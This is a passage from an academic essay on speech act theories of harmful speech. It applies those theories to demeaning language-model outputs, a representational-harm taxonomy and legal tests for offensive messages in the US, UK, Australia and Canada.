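McGowan tries to explain how ordinary speakers can enact harmful norms without authority, intention or uptake. She starts from the idea that general norms govern every conversation. People should speak intelligibly, have some evidence for what they assert, and keep to the point. What these norms require at a given moment depends on what people have already said. The philosopher David Lewis compared this changing background to the score in a game. The score includes everything that affects how the conversation may properly continue, so any contribution changes the score and what is appropriate next.

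In McGowan's example, she is talking to a neighbour about his dog, Logan, when she mentions that her own dog, Braun, is afraid to be alone in the house. From then on, "the dog" refers to Braun, and it would be a mistake to use the phrase for Logan without explanation. She has enacted a small norm for this conversation without meaning to, while hardly noticing, and without having any authority over her neighbour.

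The same thing happens in other activities that have norms. A woman who mentions the stain on her blouse makes it acceptable for others to comment on it. When someone at a school reunion speaks warmly of an old friend despite having good reason to resent her, it becomes less acceptable for the rest of the group to be petty.

Abuse in the street is also a move in such an activity, ordinary social interaction. McGowan imagines a young white man who tells an Asian woman that he lost his job because of "your virus" and that she should go back where she belongs. The norm he enacts depends on the move he makes, what has happened so far, and society's general norms. He mistreats her because she is Asian, and American society already has norms that put people who are not white at a disadvantage. McGowan takes this as fairly good reason to think that the norm he enacts is subordinating. He does not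 need any power of his own to subordinate her, because that power comes from the surrounding norms.

It is hard to deny that remarks change what is appropriate next, but an abusive remark does not always make more abuse appropriate. Among people who despise racism, the man's outburst may instead make it appropriate to tell him to be quiet, in which case the norm he enacted is not harmful. McGowan accepts that social scientists must help establish which general norms exist and what harm results.

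The word "permissible" is also ambiguous. The man cannot make it right to mistreat the woman. At most he makes it accepted, but other people's acceptance seems to be an effect of his words, and the theory was not supposed to rely on effects. McGowan could reply that a chess player who attacks the king has given check even if neither player notices, because the rules and the position settle it. This reply works to the extent that social norms are as definite as the rules of chess. Some nearly are. In many workplaces, a manager's joke about an employee's accent plainly allows others to join in, but the norms among strangers on a street are much less clear.

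### Slurs and unequal roles

Popa-Wyatt and Wyatt extend McGowan's approach to slurs by adding roles to the conversational score. A discourse role is a social role that lasts for one conversation. It gives its holder a rank and rules about what they may say and how others will interpret it. In the film *In the Heat of the Night*, a Mississippi police chief questions a Black murder suspect and calls him "boy". When the suspect shows a police badge, the tone changes, and the chief is soon calling him "officer" and asking for his help. The man was a police officer all along, but he did not have that role in the conversation until then.

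On this theory, someone who slurs another person takes a dominant role and assigns the target a subordinate one, drawing on roles from a history of oppression. In McGowan's examples the new norms apply to everyone, but here they differ between the participants. The speaker may say things to the target that would be unacceptable between equals, and others may discount the target's replies. For instance, if a man uses a slur that accuses a woman of promiscuity, he can dismiss her denial as what such a woman would say.

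Popa-Wyatt and Wyatt predict that the more unjust a person considers the resulting imbalance of power, the more offended they will be. This explains why "toff" can express a good deal of contempt for the rich and remain socially acceptable, and why a bigot who overhears a slur takes no offence. It also explains why members of a group can often use a slur among themselves, since they do not fit the dominant role. But they can sometimes fit it for another reason. A Black woman in the United States successfully sued her Black manager, whose position gave him power over her, for calling her a slur. The theory fits these examples, but Popa-Wyatt and Wyatt have not measured how offence varies and recommend that somebody do so.

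It is harder to explain why the target has to accept the role. Popa-Wyatt and Wyatt agree that some attempts to assign a role fail, as when a slave uses a slur against his master. They suggest that a slur can work like an assault, shocking the target into silence and so allowing the assignment to succeed. A gay student described feeling dizzy, nauseous and unable to produce his usual witty reply after a stranger called him a slur on the subway. But if fear makes the assignment succeed, then the assignment depends partly on an effect of the slur, whereas the theory attributes it to the act of using the slur.

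Their claim about constitutive harm is also fairly modest. They hold that a slur constitutes oppression within the conversation, but leave open whether it constitutes or only causes oppression afterwards. They reject the idea that one slur could determine the target's role in every later encounter.

### Weston's objection

Weston (2022) argues in *When Does Speech Perform Regulable Action?* that speech act theory cannot show which speech the law should regulate, because all speech performs acts. Austin first distinguished utterances that state facts from utterances that do things, but later dropped the distinction because stating a fact is also doing something. Singling out hate speech because it performs an act is therefore like punishing a bank robber because robbery is more of an action than going to work. Langton had described the Nazi publisher Julius Streicher's speech as an illocutionary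 act of incitement. Weston agrees, but replies that the Nuremberg court cared about the speech because it incited persecution, not because it was an illocution.

The objection applies most directly to McGowan's earlier claim that some racist speech falls outside the principle of free speech because it is an act of discrimination. Weston thinks anyone who wants to restrict speech ought to argue for the restriction, and that this claim avoids doing so. People will tend to classify speech they already dislike as conduct, which will make their dislike look rigorous. Weston also quotes McGowan's concession that constituting harm is "a very specific way of causing it", in which people do the harm by following the norm that the speaker enacted.

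The best reply begins with Weston's own advice to ask what kind of act an utterance performs. Langton's three conditions are an answer to that question. Every utterance is an act, but very few rank a group as inferior or take away its members' powers. The theory can therefore pick out a class of speech, but showing that anyone should forbid that class also requires a moral or political premise.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McGowan compares racist remarks to a "Whites only" sign at a hotel, which American law already treats as illegal discrimination. If a remark enacts the same kind of rule as the sign, consistency is a reason to treat them alike. Weston's objection does not defeat this argument, because lawmakers have already judged that kind of act to be wrong. The argument's weak point is the comparison, since a man in the street lacks the authority over the pavement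 that a hotel's owner has over who may enter the hotel. McGowan now says it is unclear how much the distinction between causing and constituting harm matters to her legal proposal.

Weston's argument is less of a problem for a developer than for a legislator, because a developer can keep demeaning remarks out of its own product without proving that they fall outside the protection of free speech. The developer still has to explain what is wrong with the remarks, and saying that they are acts does not explain it.

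### The quoted slur and the demeaning remark

Whether a language model can perform these acts is a separate question, so suppose for now that a human adviser wrote the answers in cases 1 and 3.

In case 1 the adviser quotes a slur while explaining a court case. As Liu argues, quoting a slur does not rank anyone as inferior or put anyone in a subordinate role. *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech* (Langton, 2026) proposes that free speech is about protecting and enabling "speech acts that matter". A content policy could apply the same idea by listing acts to protect, such as explaining a judgment or reporting abuse, alongside the acts it forbids. McGowan's account adds a small reason for care. Just as mentioning a stain invites comments on it, printing the slur in full makes it more acceptable for the user to do so in the rest of the conversation, though this norm hardly subordinates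 anyone. An asterisked spelling sets a different standard.

Case 3, a useful answer with a demeaning remark in it, is much closer to what these theories describe. On Langton's original argument, the result depends on how far the adviser's authority extends. Suppose a doctor answers a question about painkillers and adds that people from a certain ethnic group exaggerate their pain. Judging complaints of pain is part of a doctor's job, so the remark ranks those patients as less credible and legitimates ignoring them. The same remark in a plumber's advice about a boiler would be just as false and insulting, but a plumber has no authority to judge pain.

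McGowan's account does not require the plumber to have authority. By making the remark in passing, he treats it as something everyone already accepts. A user who wants to object has to interrupt a conversation about a boiler, and if she lets it go, she and the plumber carry on as if they agreed. That makes it easier for either of them to say something similar.

Roles can also apply to absent people. In one of Popa-Wyatt and Wyatt's examples, two neighbours agree on a disparaging remark about Hispanic people, using a slur. When Leila, a Hispanic neighbour who did not hear the remark, joins them, they already share a view of how to treat her. A third person is unlikely to join a private chat in this way, but the user may belong to the demeaned group, in which case the adviser has lowered the standing of the person asking for help. If the user does not belong to the group and later treats its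 members worse, that is a causal harm.

None of this helps with the diet plan in case 4, because the adviser's act is giving accurate advice and any harm comes afterwards.

These theories appeal to policy writers because they allow outputs to be classified by the act they perform. A rule such as "do not rank an ethnic group as inferior" can apply to an output before anybody has read it. Some versions of the theory lose this advantage. If Maitra is right, the act depends on whether anyone objects, which nobody knows in advance. If subordination always requires uptake, the act depends on the first reader. Authority is easier to estimate beforehand, since a developer knows whether it is building a tool for screening job applicants or one for writing limericks.

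McGowan's version requires knowing a society's general norms, which people dispute, and the conversation so far, which a developer can supply. Raters and filters would therefore need to see the user's request and earlier messages as well as the output. For example, "They don't belong here" demeans people in an answer about refugees but corrects punctuation in an answer about commas.

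## Whether a language model's output can be a harmful speech act

A human adviser who adds a demeaning remark to a useful answer can mean it, take responsibility for it and apologise. When a language model produces the same remark, as in case 3, it is unclear whether anyone has performed a demeaning speech act. No employee of the developer chose the words, the user did not ask for them, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can perform speech acts. If nobody performed one, a theory that attributes the harm to the speech act seems to imply that the remark did no harm of that kind.

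Suppose a model produces the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". According to Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?*, whether it has said something depends on the framework one applies. The main disagreement is over whether a speaker needs the capacity to be held to account, a certain kind of intention, or only an audience that understands the words.

### Sanctions and intentions

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. The second requirement comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. Someone who keeps giving wrong directions loses credibility and is worse off for it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model also trained to give correct answers may meet the first requirement but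 fails the second. Users can mark its answers down, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that this is not bad for the model because it has no interests (quoted in Löhr, *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*).

Anyone who thinks models might have interests will reject that last step. Even if the step is right, the argument is about assertion, and a speaker can demean people without asserting anything. A business owner who puts up a "Whites only" sign excludes people without vouching for any fact, so a requirement for assertion may not apply to exclusion.

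Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, offers an argument that covers every kind of speech act.

1. Standard language models learn statistical associations, and nothing can learn about causes from associations alone.
2. A theory of mind, the understanding people use to attribute beliefs and intentions to one another, is a theory about causes. It includes, for instance, the claim that beliefs and desires together cause actions.
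3. Language models therefore lack a theory of mind.
4. To perform a speech act, a speaker must intend to affect a hearer by getting the hearer to recognise that very intention, which takes a theory of mind.
5. Language models therefore cannot perform speech acts.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had held prayers for rain within the past month. The likely explanation is that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. But someone with only the correlation could not rule out that the prayers worked.

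Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial and mainly works out what follows from it. The premise looks weak for current models. Developers also train them on tasks in which they act, for example by running a program, and then receive the result. This is closer to an experiment than to reading old records. Models also do fairly well on theory-of-mind tests. Tiehen replies that they use a different mechanism from people, but a different mechanism could still represent causes.

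Tiehen attributes to Butlin and Viebahn the view that models cannot form intentions. Their 2025 article instead bases its argument on whether a speaker is open to sanctions, so rebutting one argument does not rebut the other. Neither argument refutes a theory on which speech can harm even if the speaker intends nothing and cannot be sanctioned. McGowan's account of norm enactment, for instance, does not require intention.

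### Who might be speaking instead

Many philosophers treat the model as a proxy through which a person or company speaks. Some recent court decisions fit this view. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026) describes another German case, in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused to treat the chatbot on a medical practice's website as a third party.

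However, liability does not settle who spoke, because the law often holds people liable for harm they did not do themselves, such as a bite by their dog. *The AI agent that bit back*, from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce harmful statements. It suggests that the second kind may be more suitable when no human decided what an AI agent would say. A company could accept that kind of responsibility without having made the statement.

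Löhr thinks the proxy view leaves a gap. Speech acts usually create obligations to particular people. If I promise to mow your lawn, I owe that to you. Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning from its owner after the sale. When the owner uses it to order chocolate, Amazon clearly owes the chocolate. But the assistant might also say the sun is shining when it is not. Amazon warned the owner that the device would make mistakes while it learned, and could neither foresee nor control this one. When a statement is false, the hearer can normally demand an explanation from someone, but here there seems to be nobody to ask, which Löhr calls a speech act responsibility gap.

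Each way of closing the gap has a drawback. If the company is the speaker, it has made countless statements that nobody there foresaw. If the model is the speaker, people must stretch the idea of responsibility to cover something that may be unable to make amends or mind being blamed. If nobody is speaking, the conversation is hard to describe, because verbs such as "tell", "promise" and "apologise" imply a speaker with commitments. Löhr prefers to stretch the idea of responsibility.

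The gap is less of a problem for demeaning output than for mistakes about the weather. Löhr accepts that a company is responsible for its chatbot's racist or sexist remarks, and expects it to apologise and correct the system. The argument also relies on a device that changes after the sale in ways its maker cannot control, but many chatbots remember a user by storing notes, while the underlying model stays as the developer trained it. Organisations can also owe something to a particular person. If a shop assistant promises to hold a coat for a customer, the shop owes it to that customer to do so.

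Sometimes the user is the speaker. Someone who asks a model for insults and sends them to a colleague has insulted the colleague, just as if the insults had come from a book. *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?*, by A. Bilal Aytekin (University of Belgrade Faculty of Law), describes such insults as made through the AI rather than by it. This does not apply to case 3, because the user did not ask for the remark.

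The remaining possibility is that output counts as a speech act because people treat it as one. Their reaction isn't enough on its own, since a man who takes thunder for a threat has not been threatened. But a model's words, unlike thunder, have conventional meanings, and developers build chatbots so that people will respond to those meanings. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, calls the models linguistic machines, which can perform communication without being communicative agents. Monti argues that they can still influence people by changing the evaluative language they have for thinking about what they want. If readers' reactions settle the matter, however, a careless or hostile reader could turn an innocent sentence into an insult. A rule therefore needs to depend on how readers who know the language and the context would understand the output.

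An institution can also decide in advance what a machine's output will count as. Many tennis tournaments, for example, use an electronic system to call balls out. The system has no intentions and nobody chooses the individual calls, but a ball it calls out is out because the tournament has given its calls that effect. Langton's comparison with an umpire therefore depends on the authority behind the call rather than on what is in the umpire's mind.

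### A taxonomy of system behaviour

Developers need a way to classify output even while philosophers disagree about what counts as a speaker. Corvi, Washington and colleagues at Microsoft Research propose one in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025). They treat all harms caused by a language system as perlocutionary effects of certain types of illocutionary act. They use "illocutionary act" to mean a behaviour of the system, and "perlocutionary effects" to mean the effects of that behaviour in the world. They reject the idea that a model has intentions.

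They also distinguish an illocutionary act from its illocutionary effect, which follows from the act as a matter of language. If someone at dinner asks "Can you pass the salt?", the act is a request, and its illocutionary effect is that the hearer has been asked for the salt. The perlocutionary effects might include the hearer passing the salt, throwing it, or passing the pepper instead.

A representational harm occurs, on this account, when an output's effects include entrenching a harmful social hierarchy, meaning an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunities than others. Corvi and colleagues define three types of act that have this effect:

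- **Stereotyping** presents the members of a group as similar to one another and different from other people, and implicitly treats the shared characteristic as a mark of who really belongs to the group.
- **Demeaning** disempowers a group by presenting it as different from others, often implying that its members are alike, but does not treat any characteristic as a mark of real membership.
- **Erasure** disempowers a group by presenting a hierarchy as simpler or more uniform than it is, so that differences which matter socially disappear.

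When the group is older people, the templates produce "All old people are forgetful" for stereotyping, "Old people are such babies" for demeaning, and "Old people shouldn't get special treatment just because they're frail" for erasure.

The full taxonomy divides the three types into 36 patterns, such as comparing a group to children or denying that it has suffered. Text can fit some of these patterns without hostile words. For example, praising a group as brave in the face of adversity counts as demeaning, because it reduces people to one flattering trait. The finer categories are useful because a filter trained to detect rudeness would probably miss such praise. However, a sincere tribute could match the same pattern.

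Other categories are harder to defend. Corvi and colleagues classify signs of the form "[Social group] only" as erasure, yet a "Whites only" sign marks a difference between groups instead of hiding one. The example about special treatment is also a position people take in ordinary debates about hiring and university admissions, so a developer that forbade every instance of the pattern would be taking sides. Anyone applying the taxonomy must first decide which differences in treatment are fair, and speech act theory provides no basis for that decision.

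According to Corvi and colleagues, an output that mentions a hierarchy entrenches it only if it also asserts that the hierarchy is right, offers a justification for it, encourages people to act on it, or tries to restructure it, for example by denying that one of the groups exists. The answer in case 1 mentions a racial hierarchy when it explains the court case, but does none of these things. It should therefore pass, even though the taxonomy lists the use of slurs as a way of demeaning people.

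### Harm before anyone reads the text

Corvi and colleagues distinguish first-order perlocutionary effects, which occur when the system generates the output, from second-order effects, which occur afterwards. Changes in people's beliefs and feelings can be of either order. They argue that entrenchment is always first-order, because a system reproduces a harmful hierarchy by producing a representation of it.

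This definition is convenient for a developer, who could identify the harm by examining the text alone. But suppose a model writes "Old people are such babies" and a filter deletes the sentence before anyone reads it. By this definition, the model has already entrenched the hierarchy, and the filter came too late to prevent that harm. It is hard to see how a sentence that nobody read could have entrenched anything.

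The claim also conflicts with Corvi and colleagues' own account of meaning. Because they deny that models have intentions, they hold that the meaning of an output depends on uptake by a human hearer. If so, the act it performs also depends on uptake. An unread sentence has had no uptake, so it has not yet performed an act that could have entrenched a hierarchy.

One could repair the account by asking how a competent reader would understand the output. A developer can judge this before anyone reads the output, and the answer does not depend on one user's mood. Entrenchment would then be a possible later effect, which could not be measured by examining outputs alone. Corvi and colleagues already argue this about another harm, reduced participation in public life, which they say is probably best measured through studies of behaviour over time.

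Separating the act from its effect makes the taxonomy more modest and more useful. Raters can label an output as demeaning without claiming to know how it affected society, and researchers can then test whether outputs with that label have any effect.

### Less outrage at a machine

Research on hiring discrimination bears on whether people respond to a model's output as they would to a person's speech. In *People less outraged by gender discrimination caused by algorithms* (2022), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues report eight experiments with more than 3,900 participants from the United States, Canada and Norway. Participants read scenarios about gender discrimination in hiring. They were less morally outraged when an algorithm caused the discrimination than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company liable. Bigman and colleagues attribute this "algorithmic outrage deficit" to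 the belief that algorithms are less likely to be motivated by prejudice.

People do not judge machines more leniently than humans in every respect. In an experiment reported in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, 195 participants judged how a human or an AI agent handled a moral dilemma. They gave the AI an average morality rating of 53, compared with 62 for the human. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the type of agent explained about 2% of the variation in ratings. Ratings of how wrong or permissible the conduct was did not differ significantly between the two.

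Neither set of results measures how offended people are by words. Rejecting a job applicant because she is a woman harms her even if no one insults her, and a dilemma about what to do may involve no insult. A more direct test would show people the same demeaning remark, tell some that a person wrote it and others that a model did, and ask how offended they were and by whom.

Still, if prejudice explains the deficit, such a test should find that readers take less offence at the message behind a remark when they believe that no prejudiced mind produced it. Offence at a forbidden word, or distress at being reminded of past abuse, should change less. The deficit would also make complaints a poor guide to how often a model demeans people, since users might not report a remark from a chatbot that they would report from an employee.

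### Whether a model can break a norm

Liu tentatively proposes that an offender must be capable of following norms. A barking dog does not meet this condition, but Liu notes that people may still take offence at the owner for failing to control it.

Leighton's distinction between norm-sensitivity and norm-responsibility helps to place language models on this scale. Norm-sensitivity is the capacity to track linguistic norms and adapt to them, while norm-responsibility is the capacity to own one's commitments and answer for them. Leighton argues that language models are highly norm-sensitive but have no norm-responsibility. If Liu's condition requires only norm-sensitivity, a model meets it, since it can avoid demeaning remarks when instructed to and can revise an answer that contains one. If the condition requires norm-responsibility, a model is more like the dog, and offence should be directed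 at whoever is in charge of it.

Aytekin reaches much the same conclusion. An AI system cannot insult anyone, because it has neither intention nor understanding, but people can still be right to take offence at what its output represents, including prejudice in the training data and failures of design. They also have grounds to complain about the output's effects, since a slur has the same history whoever or whatever produces it.

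Liu's condition is easiest to meet for actual offence. Liu's explanation of the barking dog depends on the listener not taking dogs to be capable of following etiquette. A user who believes that a chatbot understands the rules of polite conversation can therefore be offended by it, even if that belief is false. The offence may not be apt, however, and offence at a company that could have prevented the remark is easier to defend than offence at the model.

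### The remark without a speaker

Suppose a model answering a question about painkillers adds the earlier remark that people from a certain ethnic group exaggerate their pain. Nobody at the company intended to demean anyone, so a theory that requires such an intention applies only if the model can form one. Theories that depend on authority, rules or conventional meaning still apply, though in different circumstances.

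Whether Langton's account applies depends on how people use the model. If a hospital uses the model to sort patients' messages by urgency, and the model puts members of the group lower because they supposedly exaggerate, the hospital has ranked them as less credible. As with the tennis calls, the output takes effect because an institution has arranged for it to. In an ordinary chat, the same sentence has only the authority the user gives it. Some users trust a chatbot on medical matters as they would a doctor, but the developer cannot tell from the sentence which users do.

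McGowan's account needs less adjustment because a speaker can change what is acceptable in a conversation without understanding the change, just as a chess program can give check without knowing what check is. A model's passing remark about pain can make similar remarks more acceptable, though the effect is weaker if the user treats the remark as a malfunction. The role theory of slurs is harder to apply because it involves the speaker taking on a dominant role with a history, and a program has no obvious place in that history.

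Under the repaired version of Corvi and colleagues' taxonomy, the remark belongs to a harmful type regardless of what the model is. It stereotypes a group, and it also matches one of their patterns of erasure because it dismisses the group's suffering. Two raters could therefore choose different labels while agreeing that the output is unacceptable, and a developer should not count the different labels as a disagreement about whether to block it.

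A developer could write a rule such as "do not produce text that a competent reader would understand as ranking an ethnic group as inferior". This rule does not depend on what the model meant. It also applies to a draft that a filter deletes, so the developer can count the draft as a model failure without claiming that it harmed anyone.

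## How the law turns an audience's reaction into a test

Lawyers have long worked with rules about how a competent reader would understand a text. The terms "threatening", "abusive" and "grossly offensive" all seem to refer to somebody's reaction, yet people need to know before they speak whether the law allows it. Courts deal with this by deciding three things: whether to examine the words, their likely effect or their actual effect; whose reaction to use as the standard; and what the speaker must have intended or known. They rarely rely on a count of the people who were upset.

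### Incitement, insult and threats in the United States

The American test for incitement resembles Mill's distinction between criticising corn dealers in a newspaper and doing so before a mob outside a corn dealer's house. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a rally that the Klan might have to take revenge on the government. The state may punish a call to break the law only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The test depends on what listeners are likely to do, so their disgust is irrelevant. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court overturned the conviction of a protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street later, because he had not addressed anyone in particular and "later" was not imminent.

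In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the only complaint was disgust. Paul Cohen had walked through a Los Angeles courthouse in a jacket that read "Fuck the Draft", and a court convicted him of disturbing the peace by offensive conduct. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because nobody had reacted violently or threatened to, and people in the corridor could look away. Feinberg treats avoidability as one factor in his balancing test, but it mattered much more here. Justice Harlan also saw no principled way to separate this word from other offensive ones, and observed that words convey emotion as well as ideas, so a politer slogan would have lost part of the message.

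The law does protect people from the fear that threats cause. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She kept blocking him, he kept opening new accounts, and she became frightened enough to cancel performances. Colorado convicted him on the ground that a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, but the state must also prove that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence.

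The Court required recklessness to give speakers a margin for error, not because it thought careless threats frighten people less. Without that margin, people who cannot predict how a jury will read their words may keep quiet about things they have every right to say.

### The hostile workplace

Teresa Harris was a manager at an equipment rental company. Its president told her in front of colleagues, "You're a woman, what do you know", and suggested that they go to a hotel to negotiate her pay rise. The lower courts rejected her claim because his remarks had not seriously damaged her psychological well-being. In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), the Supreme Court held that she did not have to prove such damage. An employee has to show that she found the workplace hostile or abusive and that a reasonable person would too. Judges consider how frequent and severe the conduct was, whether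 it was humiliating or merely offensive, and whether it interfered with her work.

This test considers both the employee's feelings and a reasonable person's reaction because an unusually sensitive employee could otherwise make almost any office unlawful, and an employer could be liable for banter that everyone involved had enjoyed. A court can apply both parts only because it hears from the employee after the event. A developer who screens an output before anyone reads it can apply only the reasonable-person part.

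### Abuse of a group in Australia and Canada

Section 18C of Australia's Racial Discrimination Act makes it unlawful to do something in public that is reasonably likely to "offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate" someone, if it is done because of their race or ethnic origin. It is a civil provision, so a breach is not a crime. Judges have confined the section to profound and serious effects, although "offend", taken literally, would set a very low threshold. Section 18D protects artistic work, academic discussion and fair comment if the speaker acts reasonably and in good faith.

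In *Eatock v Bolt* (2011), the Federal Court had to decide whose reaction to consider when newspaper articles suggested that fair-skinned Aboriginal people had chosen their identity for personal advantage. The judge asked how a reasonable member of that group would respond, rather than the general public, because the public's standard might reproduce the prejudice the Act exists to counter. This approach can protect a small minority, which Feinberg's early requirement of near-universal offence would leave unprotected. But it relies on a judge, who often belongs to another group, to imagine the reasonable member's response, and members of a group disagree with one another about what is offensive.

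Courts can still draw fine distinctions with this standard. In *Wertheim v Haddad* (2025), the same court found that a Sydney preacher's online lectures breached section 18C by making disparaging generalisations about Jewish people. It did not extend that finding to passages criticising Israel and its army, because a reasonable listener would not take them to be about Jews in general.

Canadian judges instead consider how a publication is likely to make others feel about the group it targets. William Whatcott had distributed flyers attacking gay people, and Saskatchewan's human rights code prohibited publications that exposed a group to hatred or that ridiculed, belittled or affronted the dignity of its members. In *Saskatchewan (Human Rights Commission) v. Whatcott* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada struck out the words about ridicule and dignity and kept the ban on hatred, which it limited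 to extreme feelings of detestation and vilification. Judges must decide whether a reasonable person, aware of the context, would think the publication likely to expose the group to such feelings. The author's intention is irrelevant. The Court found that two of the four flyers broke the ban and two did not. Bill C-9, which the federal government introduced in September 2025, drew on the same line of cases to define hatred in the criminal law.

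Under the Australian test, the court imagines how the targets will feel, and under the Canadian test, it predicts how other people will come to feel about the targets. A courteous article full of invented crime statistics might fail the Canadian test while provoking little immediate reaction among readers who don't spot the invention. The satirical verse in case 5 may wound believers deeply without leading anyone to detest them, so it would probably pass the Canadian test. Section 18C would not normally apply to the verse either, since it covers race and ethnic origin, and religion only where a religious group is also an ethnic one.

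The Canadian approach depends on a prediction about readers' attitudes, and the experiments on exposure to hate speech give only weak support for such predictions. The Court accepted a reasonable apprehension of harm in place of proof.

### Gross offence in Britain, and an offence Parliament never passed

In British law, section 127(1) of the Communications Act 2003 makes it a crime to send a grossly offensive message over a public network. In *DPP v Collins* (2006), Leslie Collins had repeatedly telephoned the offices of his Member of Parliament and used racist terms for ethnic minorities, sometimes in recorded messages. Some staff found the calls shocking and others did not. The magistrates acquitted him, but the House of Lords held that at least some of the messages were grossly offensive by the standards of an open and just multiracial society. Collins committed the offence when he sent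 them, whoever heard them. The offence also required that he intended the words to be grossly offensive to the people they were about, or was aware that those people might take them that way.

This allows a court to judge a message that nobody has heard. The Lords could allow this because they thought the section was meant to keep a public service free of messages that violate society's basic standards, rather than to protect any particular listener. Later criticism began from the point that a message can violate those standards without harming anybody.

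The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, argued in *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021) that categories such as "indecent" and "grossly offensive" criminalise some harmless messages and miss some harmful ones. Sexual messages that two adults send each other might count as "indecent", though they hurt no one. In the *Chambers* case, prosecutors charged a man over a Twitter joke about blowing an airport "sky high", and the High Court eventually quashed his conviction. Someone who exploits a recipient's known vulnerability may do serious damage without using any words that fit the categories.

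It recommended a new offence with three elements:

1. The defendant sends a communication that is likely to cause harm to a likely audience.
2. The defendant intends to cause that harm.
3. The defendant has no reasonable excuse.

Harm meant psychological harm amounting at least to serious distress. The likely audience was anyone who, at the time of sending, was likely to see or hear the message. Courts would have to consider that audience's characteristics and whether the message contributed to a matter of public interest. The Law Commission reasoned that the sender's guilt lies in sending a message likely to cause harm, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone was distressed.

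Higson-Bliss, in *Prosecuting Communication Offences*, traces the idea to New Zealand's Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015. The New Zealand offence is narrower than the English proposal in one respect. Prosecutors must prove both elements in *Harris*, that the message would harm an ordinary reasonable person in the victim's position and that it did harm the victim, as well as an intention to harm. The English proposal kept the intention but replaced the other two elements with a test of whether the message was likely to cause harm.

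Critics objected mainly to the forecast of harm. The Free Speech Union's *The Law Commissions Proposals* described "psychological harm" as too vague and subjective, and called for any new offence to require proof of serious harm and a realistically defined audience. Others feared that people could be prosecuted for political opinions that upset somebody. The Law Commission replied that the existing categories only look more certain and conceal "intense subjectivity". It also argued that a law based on context cannot and should not classify words in advance. Two friends may enjoy a joke that would be very distressing elsewhere, and an intimate image that partners share willingly can later be used to threaten one of them. After consultation, the Commission also tightened the mental element. An early version would have covered a sender who was merely aware of a risk of harm, but the final one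 required an intention to cause it.

The government put the offence into its Online Safety Bill in 2022. That summer Kemi Badenoch, then a candidate for the Conservative leadership, said that Parliament should not be "legislating for hurt feelings". In November ministers removed the offence, citing freedom of speech. They also abandoned the plan to repeal the older offences that the new one was meant to replace, so sending a grossly offensive message remained a crime.

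This was an odd result for a defence of free speech, because the surviving section 127(1) has no threshold of harm, a weaker mental element, and a central term at least as vague as "serious distress". The critics had a better point about the audience. The Law Commission accepted that a likely audience might include people to whom a third party was likely to show the message. A blunt post about religion or war that reaches a hundred thousand people will almost certainly seriously distress someone. To convict its author, the prosecution would then need to prove only intention and the lack of a reasonable excuse.

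| Test | What the court examines | Whose reaction counts | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement, *Brandenburg* (US) | Likely effect: imminent lawbreaking | The people the speaker addresses | Intention to bring it about |
| Offensive display, *Cohen* (US) | The words and where they appear | Viewers who cannot look away | Not decisive |
| Threats, *Counterman* (US) | What the words convey | The recipient, read reasonably | Recklessness |
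| Hostile workplace, *Harris* (US) | Actual effect, and whether it is reasonable | The employee and a reasonable person | No intention to create hostility |
| Grossly offensive message, *Collins* (UK) | Content in its context | The people the message is about, by society's standards | Intention to offend them grossly, or awareness of the risk |
| Section 18C (Australia) | Likely effect on the targets | A reasonable member of the group | No intention to offend, but the act must be because of race |
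| Hate publication, *Whatcott* (Canada) | Likely effect on attitudes to the group | The wider public, as a reasonable person would predict | None |
| Law Commission proposal (2021) | Likely effect: serious distress | Anyone likely to encounter the message | Intention to cause it |

### When nobody meant the words

A court that applied these tests to a chatbot's reply would often have nothing to enter in the last column. It cannot put the model on trial, so it would have to look for intention in the user or the developer. A user who sends a neighbour a threat that the model wrote has that intention, but in case 3 neither the user nor the developer intended the demeaning remark.

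The company knows that its model will sometimes write menacing replies, but it is doubtful that this amounts to recklessness. To convict Counterman, the state had to show that he was reckless about his own messages to one woman. A developer who knows that one reply in a million will be menacing is more like a car manufacturer who knows that some brakes will fail, and courts usually deal with that kind of knowledge through negligence and product liability.

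In US defamation law, a public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) discusses the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its AI tools. The suit offers a "sensational" theory of how to prove malice, based on chatbot output that allegedly incriminated Google. That output would be weak evidence, because a system that produces false statements about Starbuck can also produce them about Google's motives. Google's internal records of what it knew and when would be better evidence.

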